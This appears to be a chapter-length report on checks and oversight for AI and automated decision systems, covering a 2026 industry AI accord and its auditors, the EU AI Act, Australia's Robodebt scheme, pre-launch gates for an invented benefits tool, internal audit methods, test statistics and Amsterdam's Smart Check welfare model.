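On 3 December administration officials met the companies to set dates, with SpaceX attending as the new owner of xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December. They also committed to setting minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance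 by the same date. An auditor hired on schedule may therefore start work a month before the standards for the audit exist, and the company being audited will write those standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outside evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to what its own risk assessment staff have. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks for Anthropic, still needs the company's approval to publish.

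OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI described the agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

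### Rules with legal force

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding, and the European Commission can fine a provider that breaches them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

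The code's chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles risk. Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk work and must not also run research or product development. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, assures the overseeing body that the processes are adequate, with outside help where appropriate. The Accord has no comparable rule against the risk officer also running products.

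Two American states have focused on the auditor. Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits, which prevents a company from relying on one good report for years. But a developer can train and release several models between audits, so the audit can't replace a check that each model must pass before release.

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 requires auditors to enrol with a state agency, which publishes information about them and lets people report misconduct. It also bars auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, which removes one reason to be lenient. However, enrolment doesn't show that an auditor is good at finding faults in a model.

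### Should companies police themselves?

Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The best argument for self-policing is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. If a legislature wrote detailed tests into law today, everyone might have to keep using them after better ones appeared. The companies have the expertise and can change their procedures quickly.

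Voluntary agreements also allow some progress while lawmakers are still debating. Zuckerberg presented the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). METR got its right to publish without a statute. Legal duties can also burden small developers, who may be unable to afford an audit that Google could easily pay for.

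A company that makes a voluntary promise can also reinterpret it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the November agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise. An evaluator who shares that view can complain publicly but has no obvious way to make OpenAI do more.

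Internal checkers are even more exposed to pressure, because the company pays their salaries. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the risks of self-policing. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to wait.

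Law has its own weakness, which is that it often arrives late, as Michigan's claimants found.

The two sides are mostly addressing different questions, so they disagree less than it appears. Lawmakers can require independent audits, protect auditors from dismissal and guarantee publication without knowing which test will best detect a deceptive model in 2028. Immature methods are a good reason to leave the choice of tests to standards that experts revise often, but they do little to justify letting a company choose whether it has an auditor.

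### How the division fails

The best evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a random group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

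The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered, and a smokestack is easier to measure than a language model. It still supports paying AI auditors from a common fund and letting someone other than the client assign them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, while stating that pooled or government funding would be better. A common fund needs a levy and an administrator, who may assign an auditor who doesn't know the technology. METR avoids the conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but it depends on donors and public bodies instead.

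Even a fully independent auditor can examine too little. Apollo's head of research complained in December that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of Apollo's assessment as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief replied that this misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

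The remedy for a narrow scope is to have the board committee or regulator decide what the evaluation covers, and to let the evaluator publish a list of what it requested but did not receive. Readers are then less likely to mistake a favorable report on one component for approval of the whole system. A wider scope costs more, takes longer and exposes more trade secrets.

Sometimes a committee has enough authority but finds out too late to use it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Accord would not clearly prevent a repeat, because it requires reports to the committee but doesn't specify when. An organisation can require the committee's written decision before a launch. This delays launches and takes directors' time, so the organisation also needs a rule for which changes are small enough to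 skip the committee. Builders will then be tempted to describe their changes as small.

A second overseer may add little protection if he relies on the first. Suppose a caseworker catches 80 of every 100 wrong outputs. If her supervisor independently checks the outputs she passed and is equally good at spotting errors, he catches 16 of the 20 she missed, and four get through. If he trusts her and signs whatever she has passed, all 20 get through with two signatures on each. She may also check less carefully because she knows he will review her work.

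To prevent this, the supervisor can record his own judgment before seeing hers, and each can state in writing what they did not check. The organisation then pays for the same work twice. It may still catch fewer problems than calculated, because two people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

### Decision rights in an invented benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI tool that flags claims for possible overpayment. A delivery director runs the team that builds the tool, a head of controls tests it, and a chief auditor examines the work of both. The oversight committee is made up of board members with no management job, and a public inspectorate regulates the agency.

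| Decision | Who proposes it | Who can block it | Who settles a disagreement | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the project | Delivery director | Head of controls | Oversight committee | No money for development |
| Set error limits | Head of controls | Nobody, but the delivery director can object | Oversight committee | The stricter limit applies |
| Launch the tool | Delivery director | Head of controls | Oversight committee | Caseworkers use the old process |
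| Change the model or its threshold | Building team | Head of controls | Oversight committee | The approved version stays |
| Pause the tool | Any caseworker | Nobody, once the head of controls or the duty manager orders it | Oversight committee, within five working days | Payments continue; staff use the old process |
| Restart the tool | Delivery director | Head of controls | Oversight committee | The tool stays off |
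| Waive an error limit | Delivery director | Head of controls | Oversight committee, for 90 days at most | The limit applies |
| Cut one person's benefit | Caseworker | A second caseworker | Appeals officer with no part in the case | Payment continues |
| Choose the outside evaluator and its questions | Chief auditor | Oversight committee | Inspectorate | The tool may not expand |
| Publish the evaluator's report | Evaluator | Nobody, but the agency can request redactions | Inspectorate | The undisputed parts appear |
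| Dismiss the head of controls or chief auditor | Chief executive | Oversight committee | Oversight committee, which sends its reasons to the inspectorate | The person stays in post |

The last column matters because someone always benefits from delay. Keeping the tool off during a dispute gives the delivery director a reason to hurry, which she wouldn't have if it kept running. Payments continue during a pause because someone whose payment is wrongly stopped can lose their home, although the agency will lose some money on claims that turn out to be wrong.

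Suppose the agency's limit allows the tool to flag at most 4 per cent of correctly paid claimants in any group, but in testing it flags 6 per cent of those with irregular wages. The agency has 12,000 correctly paid claimants with irregular wages, so the tool would wrongly flag 720 of them instead of the permitted 480. The delivery director wants to launch anyway and fix the fault in the next version, because each month of delay costs the agency £150,000 in undetected overpayments, but the head of controls blocks the launch.

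The two of them write down the facts they agree on and what each proposes, and the committee has ten working days to decide. The chief executive can give evidence but has no vote, because she is accountable for the agency's savings target. If the committee misses the deadline, the block stays in place.

The committee might approve the tool only for claimants with regular wages, for whom it meets the limit. If the committee decides to launch it for everyone, it has to grant a 90-day waiver, publish its reasons and send the inspectorate the head of controls' objection in her own words. When the 90 days end, the tool stops flagging people with irregular wages unless a new test shows that it meets the limit for them.

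## Checks before a system is built

The committee in that example has to rule on a finished tool. Somebody could have asked a year earlier, before the agency had spent any money, how the tool would handle irregular wages. There is a better argument for asking early than the usual one, which is that problems get more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a system. The usual argument is weaker than many who repeat it realise.

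### Repair costs and harm

The claim that errors cost more to fix later in development comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who first reported it in 1976 and made it famous in his book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). His data came from large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. On the bigger projects, fixing an error late in development cost up to a hundred times as much as fixing it at the start. The cost rose less steeply on small projects.

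*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the later citations and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's book or related work. In its small survey, practising engineers agreed with the claim about requirements errors (mistakes in the description of what the software should do) more than with any of ten other software "laws".

They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged when each defect arose, when they removed it and how long they worked. The typical requirements error took 13 minutes to deal with in the first review of the requirements and 24 minutes in system testing, near the end of development. Almost none of the differences, including this one, were statistically significant. The exception was planning errors, which took three times as long if they survived until developers tested individual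 pieces of code.

This result has limits. All the projects used one development method, which includes a lot of early review and was created by the employer of two of the researchers. Half of the projects lasted about two months or less. The data stop before delivery, so they don't include the cost of repairing software that people already use. Early repair is probably still cheaper for faults that would otherwise force a team to relabel its data and retrain the model. But there is no good modern evidence for a hundredfold saving.

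Harm to the people affected can grow with every new decision even when the fault gets no harder to fix, and this is the better reason to check a system before it is built. Suppose a program wrongly cuts ten people's benefits every working day, and a programmer could correct it in an hour. After 300 working days, the correction would still take an hour, but the program would have harmed 3,000 people. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government could have removed the central fault at any time by no longer relying on one calculation.

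### Robodebt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. But the tax office supplied yearly totals. Robodebt divided the yearly total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year and then claims benefits for the second half, when she has no work. She correctly reports no income. Her average over the year is $500 a fortnight, so the computer counts $500 as undeclared income in every fortnight of her claim. If she can't prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years ago, she gets a debt.

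Officials had averaged incomes in this way for decades, but only as a last resort. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into six people connected with the scheme, experienced compliance officers first sought details from employers and the person concerned. This took a lot of work, and in 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had tax data matches for 260,000 people for the latest year but only enough staff to review about 30,000. Its compliance branch proposed to let a computer calculate the debts without checking with employers. Recipients would have to disprove the figure, and those who did nothing would owe the money.

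In an internal minute in June 2014, the branch treated departmental policy as an obstacle but did not treat the legislation as one. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its own lawyers. In November they advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers.

That advice reached the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, in a minute from Human Services in February 2015. *Justice for Robodebt* quotes the passage in which officials told him of Social Services' advice that the plan would need a change in the law. He authorised the two departments to develop the plan further.

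Five weeks later, on 25 March 2015, the proposal went to a Cabinet committee without the warning, as part of a package of 51 from the same portfolio. It disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. The Commission called this serious corrupt conduct, but concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or by the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell.

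The scheme started as a pilot in 2015 and covered incomes as far back as 2010–11. The department paused it in January 2017 because of public criticism. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The Commission found that another official, Serena Wilson of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

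In March 2019 a government solicitor advised Human Services that Robodebt was probably unlawful. Madeleine Masterton had challenged a $40,000 debt in court, and the department avoided a ruling by dropping the debt. The scheme ran for months more, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). A second case, which Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato, established in November 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

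By then, according to *Accountability and justice*, the government had raised an estimated $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. Victoria Legal Aid records that a class action settlement in November 2020 brought more than $751 million in repayments and $112 million in compensation. Many people also suffered psychological harm, which the refunds didn't undo.

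### The power that the first checkers lacked

The lawyers at Social Services reached the right answer four months before Cabinet's committee met. But they couldn't ensure that their advice went with the proposal to the people who would decide on it, or delay the proposal until somebody responded.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry that preceded the corruption investigation, recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go with it to ministers. Officials should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal office, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. Lawyers at the two departments should finalise draft advice within three months or document why they won't. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government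 has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

Some staff had even less influence than the lawyers. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Her director shared her reservations but felt too pressed for time (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The Royal Commission wanted departments to consult front-line staff and the main advocacy groups on such changes.

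Such rules may not stop somebody who is willing to mislead colleagues. A manager who can leave averaging out of a proposal can also write, falsely, that no change in the law is necessary. But a false statement is riskier to make than an omission because it is easier to trace to its author. Checkers are also harder to fool if they can inspect the design itself, including the steps the computer will follow to calculate a debt, instead of relying on a summary from the people who want approval.

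### The first gate

The benefits agency with the overpayment tool can illustrate a proper check, starting when the tool is only an idea.

The delivery director first states a purpose that the agency could fail to achieve and that doesn't assume AI is the way to achieve it, such as "Find overpayments above £500 that come from unreported earnings, within three months". "Use AI to modernise compliance" is useless as a purpose because any AI project would achieve it.

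Next, a lawyer who doesn't report to the delivery director confirms the legal basis for each step: obtaining wage data, comparing them with claims, calculating a debt and demanding the money. A general opinion that the agency may recover overpayments isn't enough. Australia's government could recover real debts, but it had no authority to treat somebody's average income as what they had earned.

The agency then asks whether a simpler method would do. It takes 1,000 closed claims, of which investigators know that 100 involved overpayments, and tries a plain rule that flags anyone whose employer reported at least £200 a month more than they did. The rule finds 70 of the overpayments. A trial AI model finds 76, with the same number of false alarms. If the agency handles 50,000 claims a year and the average overpayment is £800, the model's advantage is worth:

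6 ÷ 1,000 × 50,000 × £800 = £240,000 a year

If the model would cost more than that to build and run, the agency should use the rule. If the model would cost somewhat less, the rule may still be the better choice, because it is easier to explain to a claimant and a gap of six cases might be due to chance.

The team also lists the people the tool could harm and ranks the effects by severity and reversibility, as in the inventory of decisions. The list should be more specific than "claimants" and include people with two jobs, people whose employers report wages late, and people in hospital who won't open the agency's letter. The last group matters most if the agency plans to treat silence as agreement, as Robodebt did.

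The team consults caseworkers and claimants' advisers while the design can still change. It shows them a draft letter and a few worked cases, then records each objection and what it changed in response, or why it changed nothing. This takes weeks, and some advocacy groups may oppose any automation at all. The oversight committee doesn't have to agree with them, but it should read their objections in full.

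Before anyone sees test results, the committee sets the conditions for abandoning the project. The project might stop if the lawyer finds that one step has no legal basis, if the team can't get monthly wage data within six months, or if a test on past claims exceeds the agency's 4 per cent limit on wrongly flagged claimants. The committee sets these conditions early because, once the agency has spent £2 million, almost everybody involved will consider a result of 5 per cent close enough.

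The committee then approves the project, refuses it or sends it back, and gives written reasons. A project refused at this point has taken a few weeks of staff time.

All these checks would be excessive for a chatbot that helps people find forms. A small project with minor and reversible effects needs only a page of answers and one signature, provided someone outside the project agrees that it is small.

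### What governments require

Several governments now require part of this exercise as an impact assessment. Before using a system, an organisation must assess in writing whom the system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Three of the best-known versions differ in what triggers them and in whether anyone can use them to stop a project.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who reviews it | Can it stop a project? |
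|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A federal department plans a system that makes or supports administrative decisions | The department, with expert review above the lowest of four impact levels; the public can read the result | At the top two levels, the system needs approval from the head of the department or from the Treasury Board, a Cabinet committee |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 of the EU AI Act | A public body, a private provider of public services, or a firm that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life or health insurance is about to use a high-risk system | The organisation itself, which notifies the market regulator of the results | Nobody has to approve it before use begins |
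| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency uses AI as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Somebody in the agency who didn't build the system | The agency must stop uses that lack the minimum safeguards, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver |

Canada's version starts earliest, with a questionnaire that the department answers at the beginning of the design stage and again before launch. The score determines the system's impact level. A department that claims at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards gets a 15 per cent reduction in its score. This reduction moves a system that scores 55 per cent from the third level to the second, where the head of the department doesn't have to approve it. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the department counts its own points, so an expert reviewer should check whether the safeguards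 exist.

The EU assessment covers who will be affected, which harms are likely, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. It comes just before first use, when the supplier has usually finished building. The buyer can still refuse the system or limit its use but has little chance to change the design. The assessment becomes mandatory only when the Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect, so nobody can measure compliance yet.

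The American memorandum, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, has the clearest rule on stopping. Its weak point is that the chief AI officer, who can grant waivers, is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI. The shuttle investigators warned NASA about this sort of double role.

Some of these triggers would not have applied to Robodebt. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could do in a spreadsheet, so it probably wouldn't count as AI under the European or American rules. Canada's rules cover automated decisions whether or not they involve AI, so they would have required the department to publish its assessment. Outsiders might then have seen the averaging before the first letters went out. An organisation writing its own policy should copy the Canadian trigger.

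### Writing the oversight into the design

An impact assessment may commit an organisation to human oversight without specifying who will do what. The template that Gaube and colleagues developed from the Dagstuhl seminar covers these details. Its users first describe the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, they describe the overseers' purpose, tools, powers and reporting lines. Finally, they write down how each overseer will monitor the system, assess a risk, decide and intervene.

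In the job-interview example, writing down the roles and decision thresholds showed that the division of responsibility between two overseers was unclear. The AI system transcribes each recording before scoring it. Poor audio leads to transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores.

Gaube and colleagues don't identify the two overseers, and the completed template has three: a hiring manager who checks individual applicants, a technician who monitors the system's overall performance, and a compliance officer who judges whether reported problems are unfair. The most likely gap in oversight is between the technician and the compliance officer. Both can stop the scoring at their own discretion. If scores start falling for one language group, the technician may think fairness is the compliance officer's responsibility, while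 the compliance officer waits for a report.

The organisation could close a gap like that with one sentence saying that the technician must stop the scoring within a day if transcription errors for any group exceed a set rate, and that only the compliance officer may restart it. The hiring manager has a different problem. She is responsible for filling jobs quickly and has limited time to check each applicant, so better wording won't help unless her employer also gives her more time.

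Teams drawn from the template's creators completed the four published examples, so there is no evidence yet that ordinary organisations would fill it in as frankly or that it reduces harm. The template also lets users skip whatever they consider irrelevant, but a committee can ask for a reason wherever a part is blank.

Setting oversight requirements early matters most when an organisation buys its system. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends setting them separately for each system, even when two systems are technically similar, and including them in the design or procurement documents. A buyer who asks for a pause function before signing the contract can choose another supplier if the first one says no, but a buyer who asks afterwards may have to pay extra for it.

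### Assessments written to justify a decision

An organisation can complete every form even if it has already made its decision. The papers from Robodebt's early months show how a reviewer might notice this.

One sign is a savings estimate made before the basic questions are answered. On 12 November 2014 Withnell wrote that savings would probably approach $1 billion over four years. A colleague had noted the same day that the plan needed a policy change and that Social Services hadn't yet said whether it supported one. From then on, anyone who raised a legal problem was also putting the projected $1 billion in savings at risk.

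Looking at how the team handled objections also helps. A lawyer in Human Services had worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Collins's director, Jason Ryman, replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". According to Collins's later evidence, the consensus after talks with the lawyers was that internal reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. That left the people who received wrong debts to find and correct the department's mistakes.

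Some tests can only encourage the people who run them. Late that November, staff applied averaging to records from 2010–11, and 94 per cent of the cases produced a debt. Staff could not tell from this figure alone whether the debts were real or the method had created them. Asking the employers in 100 of those cases what they had paid each fortnight would have shown which was true.

The most reliable sign that an assessment was edited to suit a decision is a warning that disappears while the design stays the same. The minister's minute in February 2015 included the need for a change in the law. The Cabinet proposal in March did not, although averaging was still part of the plan. A reviewer can ask for every version of an assessment and, for each deleted warning, the design change that made it unnecessary. If nobody can identify one, someone probably edited the text to suit the decision.

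Reviewers should also be suspicious of advice that an organisation seeks after launch. The Royal Commission found that Social Services obtained new legal advice in 2017, after the Ombudsman began investigating, and that the advice was wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. According to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023), the department's legal team sought advice that September to justify the averaging already in use.

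An honest team may realize only after launch that it forgot to ask a question, so asking it late doesn't prove bad faith. The reviewer can ask what the team would have done if the answer had been no, and whether anyone wrote that down before the team had the answer.

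## Checks during building, testing and launch

Once the oversight committee has approved the idea for the overpayment tool, the tool has to pass five more gates, from data to launch. The benefits agency sets each pass mark before the team has any results, as it does with the conditions for abandoning the project. The example gates below use invented figures.

| Gate | Evidence | Pass mark | Who judges | If it fails |
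|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 500 wage records traced back to employers; 200 old cases that two investigators judge again separately | At most 5 wrong records; agreement on at least 180 cases; at least 600 correctly paid claimants in every group | Head of controls | The team finds better data, or the committee ends the project |
| Design | Caseworkers try 20 worked cases on a mock-up; staff rehearse a pause | Caseworkers can explain every flag; staff can stop the tool within an hour | Head of controls | Training doesn't begin |
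| Trained model | A test on closed claims that the team has never seen | More overpayments found than the plain rule finds; at most 15 wrong flags per 600 correctly paid claimants in any group | Testers in the control unit | The team takes a new test with new claims; after two failures the committee decides whether to go on |
| Limited trial | Three months of new claims, which the tool scores and investigators check, with no effect on claimants | The same marks as for the trained model | Head of controls, after the chief auditor checks the records | The tool stays off |
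| Launch | Results for the exact version due to launch; all open objections; a rehearsed return to the old process | Every earlier mark met; a written answer to each objection | Head of controls; the committee settles disputes | Caseworkers keep the old process |

The data gate would have caught Robodebt's reliance on yearly totals. It also covers the labels, which are the past verdicts from which a model learns to recognize overpayments. If two investigators often reach different verdicts on the same file, the model will learn their habits as well as the facts.

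At the design gate, if a caseworker can't explain to a claimant why the mock-up flagged her, the team has to choose different inputs or a simpler type of model, because a more accurate model won't fix this problem.

### The internal audit procedure

Aircraft and medical device makers have long documented and checked their products stage by stage. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) adapted this practice to AI. They observed that outside auditors usually start work after a system has harmed people and can see only its outputs, so they proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit the system before launch, with access to its data, its documents and the people who build it.

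"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" sets out a procedure called SMACTR, named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles.

In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's declared principles apply. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, but barely examine the system itself at this stage. A mistake by the child abuse tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger, while the photo booth seems harmless.

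In the mapping stage, the auditors record who built which part and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a design could fail. They find that the photo booth could exclude people who smile differently, including some autistic people.

During artifact collection, the auditors gather the paperwork and use a checklist to confirm that every document exists before they go on. The documents include a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from, and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or younger.

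In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree on repairs with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to switch it on. It might cancel the child abuse tool. The documents go into a design history file so somebody can later reconstruct each decision.

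Raji and colleagues left open how good a system must be to pass each gate. For example, their procedure doesn't specify how close the error rates of two groups must be. The researchers suggest developing thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and describe internal audit as one part of a wider system of checks.

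### What others have learned from internal audits

The most concrete uses of the method are in medicine. In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Liu, Glocker and colleagues adapted it to clinical AI and proposed that hospitals and developers share responsibility for it. One of those colleagues, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, also led an audit of a model that finds hip fractures in X-rays.

That model had beaten five radiologists on 400 images. It scored 0.994 and the radiologists scored 0.969, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*. The score is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen fractured hip above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the audit found barriers to clinical use, including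 a drop in the share of fractures the model caught at the preset threshold.

Both results can be true, because a model can rank images well while its scores shift downwards on unfamiliar X-rays. A hospital that flags every score above 0.5 would then miss fractures that score 0.4. A pass mark should therefore apply to the model's performance at the threshold staff will use.

Outside medicine, the evidence is thinner. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that most AI audits are internal and their results aren't always public, so outsiders can't easily judge how much harm the audits prevent. The missing thresholds also remain a problem. In interviews for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), four people complained that nobody had defined an effective audit, and three worried that companies would cut internal oversight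 in a downturn.

The procedure also covers only part of a system's life. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) criticises it for targeting one phase and argues that an audit method should work at any phase, for both internal and external auditors. An external auditor without the developer's cooperation has to improvise, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) did with only part of the social network's code. These limits are reasons to combine the procedure with other checks, but they don't count against using it before launch, which is what Raji and colleagues designed it for.

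### What a clean test allows

Suppose the agency tests its tool on 300 claims and the tool makes no serious errors. A tool that makes a serious error in one of every 200 claims, on average, would pass the same test more than a fifth of the time, so the delivery director can't conclude that the agency's tool makes none.

The calculation starts with the chance that a tool with failure rate p gets through n trials without failing, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce such a test only 5 per cent of the time:

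(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small failure rates, this gives a 95 per cent upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the agency makes 50,000 decisions a year, that is compatible with up to 500 failures a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent, or 50 failures a year, takes about 3,000 clean trials.

After one failure, the bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the agency would need roughly 470 trials, instead of 300, to claim a rate below 1 per cent.

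The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing thirty rewordings of each of ten claims does not give 300 independent trials. And if only 30 of the 300 claimants have two jobs, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate for people with two jobs is probably below about 10 per cent. That limit is too high to be reassuring if each failure stops someone's rent money.

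Luck also matters where the agency tolerates some errors. Its limit is 4 per cent, which is 24 wrong flags in a test of 600. If the agency allowed up to 24 wrong flags, a tool whose true rate was slightly above the limit would pass about half the time. If it allowed only 15, the tool would pass less than 5 per cent of the time.

Under the stricter mark, a tool with a true rate of 3 per cent would fail about seven times in ten, even though it is within the limit. By testing more claimants, the agency can reduce the risk of failing a tool that is within the limit and of passing one that is over it.

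### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more precautions with its welfare model, Smart Check, than most governments do, but the trial still went badly. Caseworkers read each welfare application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted the model to take over this screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors among them.

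The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, lists data protection and human rights assessments, as well as training against automation bias. It also describes three steps between a flag and a decision, each handled by a different employee.

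Amsterdam's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the city's welfare AI experiment, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, withheld its approval and persuaded the city to drop some variables. In March 2022 it called for the experiment to end because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but it could only advise the city and had no power to stop the project.

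The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that ran its own tests on the model, shows that the definition determines which group the model seems biased against. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch.

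When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was defensible, given the harm such investigations do to applicants.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on past applications, and investigators checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also did something few organisations do, which was to measure the process it wanted to replace. It tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against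 women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that hadn't deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

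In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

### What the earlier tests had missed

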